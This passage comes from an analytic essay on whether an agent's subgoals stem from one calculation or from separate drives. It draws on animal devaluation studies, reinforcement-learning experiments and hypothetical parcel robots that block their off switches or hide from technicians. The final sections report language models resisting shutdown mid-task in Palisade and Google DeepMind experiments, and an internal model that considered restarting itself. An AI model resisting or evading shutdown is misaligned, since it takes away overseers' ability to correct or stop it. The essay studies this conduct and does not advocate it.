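| Knows that q is 1/3 | 0.556 | 0.500 |

The taste helps the badly informed agent by offsetting some of the agent's overestimates of the benefits of refusing. But it harms the well-informed agent, which now eats every time.

This explains how a drive's strength can fail to match the importance of its object. According to Samuelson and Swinkels, people don't need an evolved taste for courtship if they like sex and know that courtship leads to it. A utility for an action should make up only for the part of the action's value that the agent misjudges. The less reliable the agent's judgement, the stronger this utility may have to be. Suppose the true difference averages 0.1 + 0.5δ when the agent's estimate is δ. The best value of y is then 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the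 agent's estimates are less informative, so that the average is 0.1 + 0.1δ, the best value is 1 and the agent will practically always accept. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking, which people can delay for only a few seconds and rarely have a good reason to delay.

An agent may judge food, danger and new information with very different accuracy. If so, each of its drives will need a different correction, and a change in how well it judges food, for example, need not affect how well it judges the other two. This is close to what the plural account describes. An ideal optimizer needs no such corrections because it makes none of these errors.

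The same food can need different corrections in different situations. Samuelson and Swinkels note that people find cashews hard to resist on the coffee table but easy to leave in the pantry. They suggest that people judge the dangers of a hunting trip more reliably than the risks of passing up food in front of them. It can therefore be useful for evolution to make the sight of uneaten food unpleasant, which increases the urge to eat it without also encouraging dangerous hunts. The mathematics shows only that this would be useful under their assumptions, and the story about early hunters is more speculative.

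### Evolved curiosity

Curiosity is probably the clearest example of a convergent subgoal that became a drive. An ideal optimizer values information only because it leads to better decisions, but animals often seem to want information for its own sake. Singh and colleagues describe experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, rats crossed electrified grids to reach new spaces, and monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window.

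The psychologist Clark Hull argued that all motivation comes from bodily needs such as hunger, either directly or through learning. On this view, an animal would come to enjoy exploring because exploring had previously led to food, so its curiosity would be a learned instrumental value. Singh and colleagues give two reasons why most psychologists rejected this account. Children start to explore very soon after birth, when they have had little opportunity to learn that it brings rewards. Also, a learned reward usually loses its appeal when the original reward stops following it, but exploring remains attractive. They conclude that evolution built curiosity in.

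To show how this could happen, they treated evolution as a search for the reward that makes a learning agent most successful. In their first experiment, an agent lives in a grid with two boxes that may contain food. The food escapes from an open box, so the agent has to find a closed one, open it and eat immediately. The boxes are in different corners in different lives. The researchers tested 54,000 ways of rewarding the agent and measured how much it ate on average under each.

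When food was available throughout the agent's life, the best reward function gave a large reward for eating and a smaller one for having just opened a box. In another version, food was absent for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best reward function also favoured opening boxes when the agent was hungry, by penalizing it less than other states. An agent with this reward function spent the first half of its life "playing" with the boxes and learned how to get to them, so it could start eating as soon as food appeared.

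This agent ran back and forth between the boxes, which got it more food than waiting at one. An agent with the best reward based only on eating usually stayed near one box and waited for it to close. Some reward functions kept both boxes open even more often than the best reward overall did, but agents with these rewards ate less because they didn't take the time to eat. A drive to open boxes can therefore be too strong as well as too weak.

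Singh and colleagues think a simple reward for eating would have sufficed if their agents had lived long enough, in an unchanging environment, with a learning method that always found the best policy. Curiosity was useful because the agents' lives were short. They also argue that there is no sharp line between curiosity and drives like hunger, because eating, like exploring, only predicts reproductive success, though more directly.

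### Whether curiosity is one drive

Information seems like a single item on the list of convergent subgoals, but a bounded agent may need more than one drive to seek it well. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, in *Merits of Curiosity* (2025), simulated agents that had to learn the layout of unfamiliar environments. Each agent sought one of six rewards:

- Novelty rewards it for reaching places it has rarely visited.
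- Surprise rewards it for unlikely events.
- Information gain rewards it for events that change its model of the environment.
- A simple form of empowerment rewards it for reaching places where its actions can have many different outcomes.
- The maximum occupancy principle rewards it for surprising events and for varying its own actions.
- A sixth reward favours rare places and those that lead to isolated regions.

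With few exceptions, information gain was the best reward for discovering every part of an environment and for building an accurate model of it. Novelty was the best for visiting all parts equally often, which can let an agent notice later changes. Once an agent has finished learning, it gets little information gain from returning to familiar places. Combining novelty and information gain came close to the best result on all three measures and also did very well at collecting ordinary rewards. Gruaz and colleagues conclude that novelty and information gain are two main dimensions of curiosity.

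The results also depended heavily on the environment, so the same evolutionary pressure could produce different kinds of curiosity in different species. *Merits of Curiosity* cites studies that variously describe human exploration as a search for novelty, surprise, information gain, progress or empowerment, and suggests that they may disagree because they used different tasks. One of the studies that favoured novelty is *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

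An ideal optimizer could calculate how much each observation would improve its later decisions, including through the chance of noticing a change, and compare that with what it would lose by looking. It would not need to combine rewards for novelty and information gain. Those rewards are each easier to compute than the full calculation but are wrong in different cases, so combining them can work better than using either alone.

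Some researchers want to explain curiosity and much else with a single principle. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2024), Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues propose that agents aim to have as wide a range of future actions and states as possible, and that food and other rewards are only means to this. This is the maximum occupancy principle that Gruaz and colleagues tested. It did not generally come first on their three measures, but those measures concern exploration, not survival or the full range of behaviour the principle is supposed to explain.

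*Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (2025) describes simulated fish with a built-in drive to explore. Their reward depends on how far their current model of the world has moved from a model of what is normal for the species. The simulated fish reproduced the explainable variation in the behaviour and brain activity of real zebrafish larvae. Such a drive could plausibly explain how the larvae explore, though a different mechanism might fit the recordings equally well.

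### One network or four

An agent with several needs might learn better with a separate module for each. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues tested this in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), using simulated agents that had to keep four internal levels, like those of water and blood sugar, close to a set point of 5. Each level fell slightly at every step. The agent could raise it by moving to where the matching resource was plentiful, but the four resources were concentrated in different parts of a grid. All levels started at 0.5, and each agent had a single life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

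The researchers compared two designs with about 1.09 million adjustable parameters each. One was a single neural network that learned from one reward for all four levels. The other used four smaller networks. Each received the same information about the surroundings and all four levels, but learned from a reward for only one level. The agent added up the four networks' values for each action and chose the action with the highest total. Separate networks that learn by Q-learning, as these did, can fall short of the best joint policy, although the low discount rate of 0.5 should have limited the problem.

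Learning agents usually need to take random actions at first to discover what works. The single network did better as the researchers lengthened this period from 1 step to 10,000. With only one random step, the four modules did as well as or better than the best single networks. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modules make one another explore. When the agent goes to find water, its food module also learns about places it would not have chosen to visit.

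Halfway through the agent's life, at step 15,000, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20. The agent could no longer change that level but still had to keep the other three near their set points. The single network got worse at this and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent continued to do it well. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that modular agents also coped better with other changing environments and with more needs. It attributes this to the way modules explore and to their more efficient representation of the task.

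However, the 2022 experiment did not compare only the two architectures, because the agents learned from slightly different totals. Both received rewards for reducing their deviations from the set points. Each module's measure was the square of its own deviation, so the modules' total was

x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄²

The single network's measure was the square root of the summed fourth powers:

√(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + x₃⁴ + x₄⁴)

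These formulas give different weights to small needs. Suppose one level is 3 below its set point, another is 1 below, and the other two are at their set points. Raising the first level by 1 gives the modules a total reward of 5, and raising the second by 1 gives them 1. The single network gets 4.93 and 0.06 for the same changes, so it is rewarded much less for meeting the smaller need. The researchers judged both agents by the plain sum of the deviations, which counts the two changes equally and is therefore closer to the modules' reward.

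The difference is even greater after the disturbance. Fixing the fourth level at 20 gives it a permanent deviation of 15. If another level is 1 below its set point and the remaining two are right, correcting it still earns its module a reward of 1. The single network now gets only √(15⁴ + 1) − 15², or about 0.002, instead of the 1 it would have got if the fourth level had also been right. The 2025 review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* treats this interaction as a general property of such formulas and notes that real animals' needs also compete in this way. But here the disturbance nearly removed the single network's reward for controlling the other three levels.

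An ideal optimizer would still try to keep those levels near their set points, because that earns the most reward and it responds to any difference in expected reward, however small. A network that is still learning can have much more trouble with rewards this small, because they may be smaller than its prediction errors. Some of the modular agent's advantage may therefore come from its reward formula. A fairer test would train the single network on the sum of the squared deviations and repeat the disturbance.

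## Tests that tell one calculation from several drives

A stored drive works well only in conditions like those that shaped it. An experimenter can therefore change the conditions and see which of an agent's subgoals adjust, and whether they adjust together.

### Three robots that prepare alike

Suppose three robots deliver parcels in a building with 20 rooms. The customer is equally likely to be in any room, and each robot knows the way to ten of them. As in the earlier parcel example, a robot has a 0.8 chance of staying on and a 0.5 chance of having enough charge, and a delivery is worth 10. All three hand over the parcel if they reach the customer, but they choose their preparations differently:

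- The calculating robot works out how much each preparation would raise its expected reward.
- The power-driven robot has one stored drive, worth 0.5 for every room it expects to be able to reach.
- The three-drive robot has fixed drives worth 0.5 for blocking its off switch, 1.6 for charging and 2.0 for reading a map.

An experimenter can measure a subgoal's strength by offering one preparation at a time and raising the penalty for it until the robot refuses. In normal conditions, all three robots refuse at the same penalties. For example, the power-driven robot expects to reach 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4 rooms. Blocking the switch raises the expected number to 5, so the robot accepts a penalty of up to 0.5, as the others do.

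Each set of numbers in the table gives the highest penalties a robot will accept for blocking, charging and reading a map, in that order.

| Change | Calculating robot | Power-driven robot | Three-drive robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 1.6, 2.0 | 0.5, 1.6, 2.0 | 0.5, 1.6, 2.0 |
| The customer cancels the order | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 1.6, 2.0 | 0.5, 1.6, 2.0 |
| The robot learns all the routes for free | 1.0, 3.2, no map needed | 1.0, 3.2, no map needed | 0.5, 1.6, no map needed |
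| A wing opens with ten familiar rooms and no customers | 0.5, 1.6, 2.0 | 1.0, 3.2, 2.0 | 0.5, 1.6, 2.0 |
| Training weakens resistance to switch-off | Robot may resist in ways that training did not punish | All three subgoals weaken | Only resistance weakens |
| The robot learns from experience that preparing is now useless | All three stop at once | One lesson weakens all three | Each subgoal needs its own lesson |

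Two tests, cancelling the order and teaching the robot all the routes, are together enough to identify each robot. These predictions assume that the drives are simple. A robot that stored a separate drive strength for every situation could match the calculating robot in all the rows with numbers.

### Devaluation

Cancelling the order is a devaluation test. Psychologists developed this kind of test to find out whether a rat presses a lever to get food or because pressing has become automatic. They first let the rat earn food with the lever. They then make the food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, they return the lever but deliver no food. They withhold it because a rat that pressed automatically could otherwise learn to stop from the unpleasant result, and its behaviour would no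 longer show what it had learned before.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats one food for pressing a lever and another food regardless of what the rats did. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food, so the groups differed only in which food they disliked. In both experiments, the rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the controls. They had combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food.

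These rats had little training. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, reports that they earned 50 rewards for one press each and another 50 for an average of nine presses each. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 rewards with rats that had earned 500. After the food was devalued, the first group pressed less than rats that still liked the food, but the second group pressed about as much as rats that still liked it. When the food became available again, the devalued rats in both groups pressed less, so the rats with 500 rewards had also come to dislike the food but had kept pressing until they got it again.

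In another of Adams's experiments, some rats earned 100 rewards but also received as many free rewards as a heavily trained group had earned. Like that group, they kept pressing after devaluation, which suggests that exposure to the food, and not just repeated pressing, contributed. The schedule of rewards also mattered. In a 1983 experiment by Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams, rats stayed sensitive to devaluation if their rewards depended on the number of presses, but not if a reward became available only after some time had passed. Pressing faster earns many more rewards on the first kind of schedule but few extra on the second.

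Long training does not always produce habits, however. Nelson describes experiments by Colwill and Rescorla in which rats learned two responses for the same food, one with moderate and one with extensive training. Devaluing the food reduced both responses equally. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found that rats rewarded according to how many presses they made remained goal-directed, and seemed to become more so with training. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that the group as a whole was still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions, although some rats became less sensitive over time and others became more sensitive.

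These experiments show that an animal can switch from using an outcome's current worth to relying on a stored tendency, but not whether it has one such tendency or several. To test this in the parcel robots, an experimenter could have a robot practise charging a thousand times and map-reading ten times, then cancel the order. If the robot kept charging but stopped reading maps, that would be evidence of separately stored tendencies. A single power drive would make both continue, because both would still let the robot reach more rooms.

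### Devaluation in people

In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported that extra training had the same effect on people. Sixteen people pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack for one day, and another 15 did so for three days. Each person then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterward, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing.

Later researchers could not repeat this. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits through extra training, two of them with Tricomi's task. In another of the five, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group practised twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrode from one wrist and told the students they would get no more shocks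 there. The group that had practised more was no more likely than the other to keep responding to that wrist's signal.

Pool's and Gera's groups also failed to find the original effect, but most of their participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack even after one day of training. They concluded that the task produced habits so quickly that extra training could add little. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money, and after training they told participants that one of the two would now lose them money.

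Among the 107 people in their analysis, 55 with one day of training and 52 with three, extra training again did not increase habits. Statistical clustering separated 71 people who clearly adjusted from 36 who adjusted less, and only 12 of those 36 had received the longer training. People who rated the costly picture as less unpleasant also tended to adjust less. The correlation between adjustment and the success of devaluation was 0.32, compared with 0.20 and 0.28 in the data of Pool and Gera. These correlations are modest, so incomplete devaluation probably explains only part of the difference between people.

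The other standard test, in which a response starts to prevent the reward instead of producing it, has the same difficulty as devaluation. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report that this test did not detect habits in people either.

An experimenter who cancels a robot's delivery has to allow for similar explanations. If the robot keeps charging its battery, it might not have registered the cancellation, or it might expect another order. The experimenter could check by putting the robot at the customer's door and seeing whether it still tries to deliver the parcel.

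### Cross-effects

Cross-effects are changes in the value of one subgoal that result from making another easier. They can reveal a single calculation even if nobody can devalue the final goal. For example, once the calculating robot knows all the routes, the value of staying on and of charging doubles, so it will accept larger penalties for them. A robot with three fixed drives will accept the same penalties as before.

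A power drive can produce the same doubling, since a robot that knows twice as many routes can reach twice as many rooms. To detect this drive, the experimenter needs a change that increases power without helping the final goal, such as opening the wing with no customers. The power-driven robot will then accept a penalty of 1.0 to stay on.

How often a robot does something is a poor measure of these effects. Suppose the experimenter installs a faster charger and the three-drive robot starts reading more maps. Its drive toward maps may be unchanged, but the robot now has more time to read them. A calculating robot might read more maps for the same reason. The highest penalty a robot will accept is a better measure because it can stay the same when the robot just has more time.

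The experimenter also has to know what the calculation requires. Subgoals can help one another, as charging and knowing the route do, but they can also replace one another. A robot that gets a spare battery will seek its charger less. If it seeks maps more at the same time, both changes may still come from one calculation.

### Removal

The calculating robot could stop blocking its off switch and still charge and read maps. If it learns that blocking the switch now carries a penalty of 1, it will stop, because blocking was worth only 0.5. It will keep charging and reading maps, which are still worth 1.6 and 2.0. So if an engineer trains a robot to leave its switch alone and sees this pattern, the engineer can't conclude from this alone that the robot had a separate drive toward survival.

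The engineer can tell these cases apart by giving the robot a way to stay on that she did not punish, such as hiding from the technician. Hiding is worth as much to the calculating robot as blocking was, so it will hide if it loses less than 0.5 by doing so. A robot that has lost its drive to stay on will neither hide nor block the technician.

Training could also weaken a source common to all three subgoals. If it halves the power-driven robot's drive, the penalties the robot will accept for them fall to 0.25, 0.8 and 1.0. Halving the calculating robot's reward for a delivery from 10 to 5 has the same effect on these subgoals. But the calculating robot will then accept a penalty of only 5 to hand over the parcel, while the power-driven robot will still accept 10 because its reward for delivery has not changed.

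A removal test is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter knows what the training changed. It could have changed the robot's goal, its beliefs about penalties, a general drive or one particular drive. Measuring the untouched subgoals is not enough to tell all four apart.

### Speed

An agent's response to new information can also show how it stores the worth of its subgoals. Once the calculating robot knows that there will be no more parcels, it has no reason to prepare. A robot whose drives learn only from experience might need many useless visits to the charger before it stops going there. Those visits should also reduce its interest in maps if all its drives depend on one learned estimate of how useful power is, but they will not if its drives are separate.

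An experiment with rats shows that subgoals can adjust at different times even when they lead to the same reward. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, either pulling a chain and then pressing a lever or the reverse. The rats first worked for water and then, in a single session, for sugar solution. Half were injected with lithium chloride immediately after that session, and the other half six hours later. Earlier studies had found no devaluation after a delay that long.

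The next day, the researchers tested the rats without giving them any sugar. Rats in the immediate-injection group performed the second action less often than the others did, but the first action just as often. Once the sugar became available again, they performed both actions less often.

In a second experiment, every rat was injected immediately, and half tasted the sugar again before the test. Tasting it reduced the first action but had no further effect on the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that different processes control actions close to a reward and actions further from it.

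The rats that tasted the sugar corrected the first action without having to practise it again. They seem to have relearned what the sugar was worth and then applied this to the action. Slow adjustment therefore does not always mean that each subgoal needs separate training. An experimenter comparing two of a robot's subgoals should also choose ones about equally far from the final goal, because a difference in distance might itself explain any difference in how fast they adjust.

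### Correlated subgoals and a common cause

Someone who tests a hundred different robots may find that those that guard their off switches most strongly also collect the most resources and information. This correlation would not show that the three tendencies have a common source. Psychologists have debated a similar question about intelligence for more than a century.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman attributed this to a general ability, which he called *g*. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests, and most researchers interpret it as a cause of performance. Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations could arise without a general ability. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* describes his theory that each test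 draws on many small elements, or "bonds", some of which it shares with other tests.

For example, suppose people have 1,000 independent bonds, and each test adds up the strengths of 500 chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 250 bonds, half of those in each, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. A single general factor fitted to many such tests will account for about half of the variance. That share is in the middle of the range reported for *g*, although the example contains no general ability.

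*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* reports that Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn revived this theory in 2009, and that Kovacs and Conway proposed a new version in 2016. On Thomson's account, the correlations would disappear if each test measured only one thing, but such tests seem impossible to make. *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence* describes a related view in which the general factor is only a mathematical consequence of several processes.

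The hundred robots could have similar overlaps. Guarding a switch, finding a charger and reading a map may all depend on good cameras, a large memory and long planning, so better-equipped robots would do more of all three whether or not they had a general drive toward power. Correlations between robots also don't show how any one robot is organized. An engineer can learn more by changing a part of a single robot. Removing one of many shared elements will disturb only the subgoals that use it, while removing a common source will disturb all of them.

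### Learners that no behavioural test can separate

Bounded agents can't always be told apart either. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that giving a learner the right initial expectations has the same effect as giving it potential-based shaping rewards.

The proof compares two learners that use Q-learning. One receives the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The other receives no extra rewards, but its initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s) for every action in state s. After any experience, both learners change the relevant Q-value by the learning rate times

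r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the ordinary reward and Q stands for the Q-values of the learner with shaping rewards. That learner gets the two Φ terms as part of its reward, while the other learner gets them from the higher starting values of the two states.

Suppose being charged has a potential of 4 and being empty has a potential of 0, with γ at 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5. All the Q-values of the learner with shaping rewards start at 0. When it charges, it gets an extra reward of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so its Q-value for charging rises by half of that, to 1.8. The other learner gets no reward, but its Q-values for the charged state start at 4. Discounted by γ, that is also worth 3.6, so its Q-value for charging rises to 1.8 too.

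If they then deliver a parcel for a reward of 10 and the task ends, the extra reward is −4. The value for delivery rises by 3 in both learners, from 0 to 3 in the one with shaping rewards and from 4 to 7 in the other. The values still differ by 4, but that difference is the same for every action available to a charged robot, so it doesn't affect which one the robot chooses.

Wiewiora's result requires the two learners to have the same experiences and to choose actions by comparing the Q-values within each state. Most common methods choose this way, including those that sometimes explore at random. The learners then have the same probability of taking each action at every stage. Devaluation and speed tests cannot distinguish them, because both learn from the cancelled order in the same way.

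One learner has a permanent shaping reward for becoming charged, which resembles a drive, and the other has only an optimistic first guess. An engineer could tell them apart by switching off the shaping reward. The learner that had been receiving it would have to adjust its values and might behave differently until it did, whereas the other would have no such reward to switch off. The proof covers only potential-based rewards and learners that store a separate value for each state and action, so many other drives can still show in the behaviour of learning agents.

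### Habits that look like planning

An agent may also pass a test because it has learned a rule that suits the test. Akam, Costa and Dayan found this problem in the two-step task, a popular way to distinguish planning from habits (*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, 2015). In effect, a player chooses between a left and a right button. Each button usually leads to the room on its own side, but sometimes leads to the other room. The player may find a reward there, and each room's chance of a reward changes over time.

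Suppose a player presses the left button, unexpectedly reaches the right-hand room and finds a reward. A simple learner that repeats rewarded actions will press the left button again, but a planner will press the right button because it usually leads to the right-hand room. Researchers therefore take switching after such trials as evidence of planning.

But a player could learn the rule "after a reward in the right room, press the right button", and a similar rule for each of the other results. It would switch at the same times as the planner without predicting where a button leads. Akam and colleagues simulated this strategy in a simplified version of the task, and the usual analysis classified it as planning. Another simulated player kept an estimate of which room was currently better and used a fixed rule to choose a button based on that estimate. It earned about as many rewards as the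 planner and made very similar choices.

Comparing detailed models of each strategy could distinguish these players in simulations with 10 sessions of 10,000 trials each, but people in such experiments usually complete only about 200 trials. Akam and colleagues therefore also suggest recording brain activity or occasionally reversing which button leads to which room. After a reversal, a fixed link between the rewarded room and a button points to the wrong button, while a planner can learn the new connections and continue. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a later version of the task that includes such reversals.

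The parcel robot could pass the devaluation test in a similar way. If its training included many cancelled orders, it might have learned to do nothing whenever it receives a cancellation message. An experimenter should devalue the parcel in a way that never occurred in training, for example by letting the robot discover that the box is empty. A robot that calculates from its goal will stop preparing if it understands that an empty box earns nothing, but the learned rule will not apply because there is no cancellation message.

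### Goals and errors

All these tests are easier to interpret if the experimenter knows the agent's final goal. If a robot keeps charging after the customer cancels, an experimenter who doesn't know its goal may not be able to tell whether it has an outdated drive or is acting perfectly rationally because it values a full battery for its own sake.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe an agent as a reward function R combined with a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer who knows the policy π perfectly knows only that

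p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation. For example, a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. Watching the agent in more environments does not necessarily help, since the planner may make different errors in each.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. One very simple explanation is that the agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Another explanation comes from reversing both the goal and the planner. If a robot's behaviour fits the goal of delivering parcels and a fairly good planner, it fits equally well with the goal of not delivering them and a planner that works against its goal just as effectively as the first works toward its own. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in any reasonable programming language, reversing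 an explanation adds little to its length. They also argue for the conjecture that sensible accounts of human goals and biases are longer than the absurd ones.

The experimenter therefore needs assumptions that she cannot get from behaviour alone. If she wrote the robot's utility function and knows the robot still uses it, she can treat charging for a cancelled order as an error. She could also assume that the robot makes only certain kinds of error. Armstrong and Mindermann mention earlier methods that infer people's preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. Assuming that mistakes are random is riskier, because a mistake that an agent repeats will then look like a preference.

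A drive that is built in and does not depend on learning, as evolved curiosity seems to be, would not weaken after repeated disappointment. So a robot that still charged after a thousand cancelled orders might have a built-in drive to charge rather than value charge for its own sake. We could rule out the drive if we also assumed that all drives weaken after enough disappointment while terminal values do not.

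Looking inside the agent can help more directly. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice matching Bob's bet in a poker game. She might do this because she wants his money and thinks her cards are probably better. She might make the same choice because she wants to please him by losing and thinks, from his confident manner, that his cards are better.

But her algorithm would be different. In one version, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and matches the bet if that chance is above one half. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and matches the bet if that chance is *below* one half. Even this evidence depends on the parts of the algorithm doing what their names suggest. An engineer who finds a variable called "charging drive" in a robot's code would still have to change its value and see whether this affects only charging.

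## Evidence from trained agents and language models

An engineer who builds a parcel robot knows which calculation or drives she put into it, but nobody knows this in advance about a neural network that learned its behaviour in training. Researchers therefore have to change the network's circumstances and see how it responds. A simple video game provided an early, clear example of a means that became a drive.

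### Keys and chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a maze game with keys and chests. Opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key, while picking up a key earns nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless.

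The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest. The game displays the keys a player already holds in a corner of the screen, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach those keys instead of opening the remaining chests. The researchers do not report how often it did either. They report that it earned much less reward in the new mazes than in training, but the total reward available may differ between the two kinds of maze.

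The numbers of keys and chests explain why training did not prevent this. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, every key will open a chest, so an agent that values all keys equally behaves much like one that calculates what each key is for. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, only 3 keys are useful. A calculating agent will leave the other 7 alone unless they are on its way, but an agent with a fixed drive toward keys will collect all 10.

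*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same numbers in a later version of the game. It compares the true goal of opening chests with a goal that also rewards collecting keys. The two goals lead to similar behaviour in most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, but in most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, the second goal leads to long detours that delay opening the chests. Training for minimax regret is meant to reduce the agent's largest shortfall from the best policy in any maze. An agent with the second goal falls furthest short where most keys are useless, so the training should give it more practice in those mazes.

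Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys partly because it could pick up keys more often than open chests, which made keys easier to learn from. They connect this with Singh and colleagues' finding that limited agents can do better at their designer's goal when rewarded for something else. In training, the drive toward keys substituted well for the full calculation.

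Another of their experiments shows how hard it can be to find such a drive inside a network. The researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this error. One part of the agent estimated the value of each situation, and another chose its actions. The value estimates were highest near the end wall, and the coin had no clear effect on them. An engineer who looked only at these estimates would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. But when the researchers let it pass through the wall, it did so all 114 times it got there.

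The key collector had a drive in the sense used here, because its tendency to collect keys did not weaken when keys stopped being useful. This gives the plural account only weak support, since keys were the only convergent subgoal in the game, which had no off switch to guard or map to read. A single learned tendency to gather whatever had been useful would have produced the same behaviour. Another possible reading is that the agent had come to value keys for their own sake.

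### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Language models learn to predict text, most of it written by people, and developers then train them further to follow instructions and complete tasks. In 2025, researchers at Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, reported that some of these models avoided being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a version of the experiment with thirteen models. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, it learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems.

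The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of cases. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task reduced Grok 4's rate to 67%. It fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suspected that the models were trying to finish an assignment rather than to survive. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, their team varied the instructions and the timing of the shutdown, and ran 1,000 trials of Gemini 2.5 Pro in each condition.

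| Condition | How often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No priority rule, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to save work or submit answers early, so the first figure does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of trials. Palisade counted only successful resistance as a failure. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in every trial, 500 for each model. Palisade's own clarifications worked less well, both in its own tests and in Google DeepMind's setup, so the exact wording makes a large difference.

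The last row of the table best distinguishes the two accounts of convergent subgoals. Staying on helps a model finish its task but has no further use for that task once it is complete, as in Yann LeCun's reply about the robot that has already delivered the coffee. A model with a strong drive to survive should still have resisted shutdown at that point, but all three models complied every time. This favours a calculation based on the task over a separate survival drive. However, a weak drive would not show if the model's tendency to follow instructions were stronger.

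Commenters below the article discussed the same distinction. One argued that clear instructions can override instrumental reasoning without showing that it is absent, and that this reasoning is what makes the experiment interesting. In reply, the team distinguished "narrow" instrumental convergence, in which a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the present task, from a "general" tendency, instilled by training, to preserve itself. The narrow kind corresponds to the calculating robot and the general kind to a stored drive. The team held that narrow reasoning and instruction-following are enough to explain the results but don't rule out a general tendency. The first commenter thought the distinction unnecessary, arguing that a model that thinks harder will find that staying on helps with more and more tasks.

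The models may also have treated the shutdown as a puzzle. In 33% of the cases where Gemini had no advance instruction and failed to comply, it considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. When it was instructed to allow shutdown, it failed less often, but it considered this possibility in 89% of the failures. Thorstad adds that nothing harmful depended on the maths problems, that they were a single kind of task, and that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4.

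A case from ordinary use is harder to dismiss as a puzzle. IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report on a disclosure by OpenAI, describes an internal model that learned, while assisting a researcher, that a system update would shut it down. The model considered arranging its own restart but instead left handover notes and warned the researcher. Either a restart or a handover would have kept the work going, so the case does not show whether the model had any separate interest in its own survival.

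### Changing how useful a shortcut is

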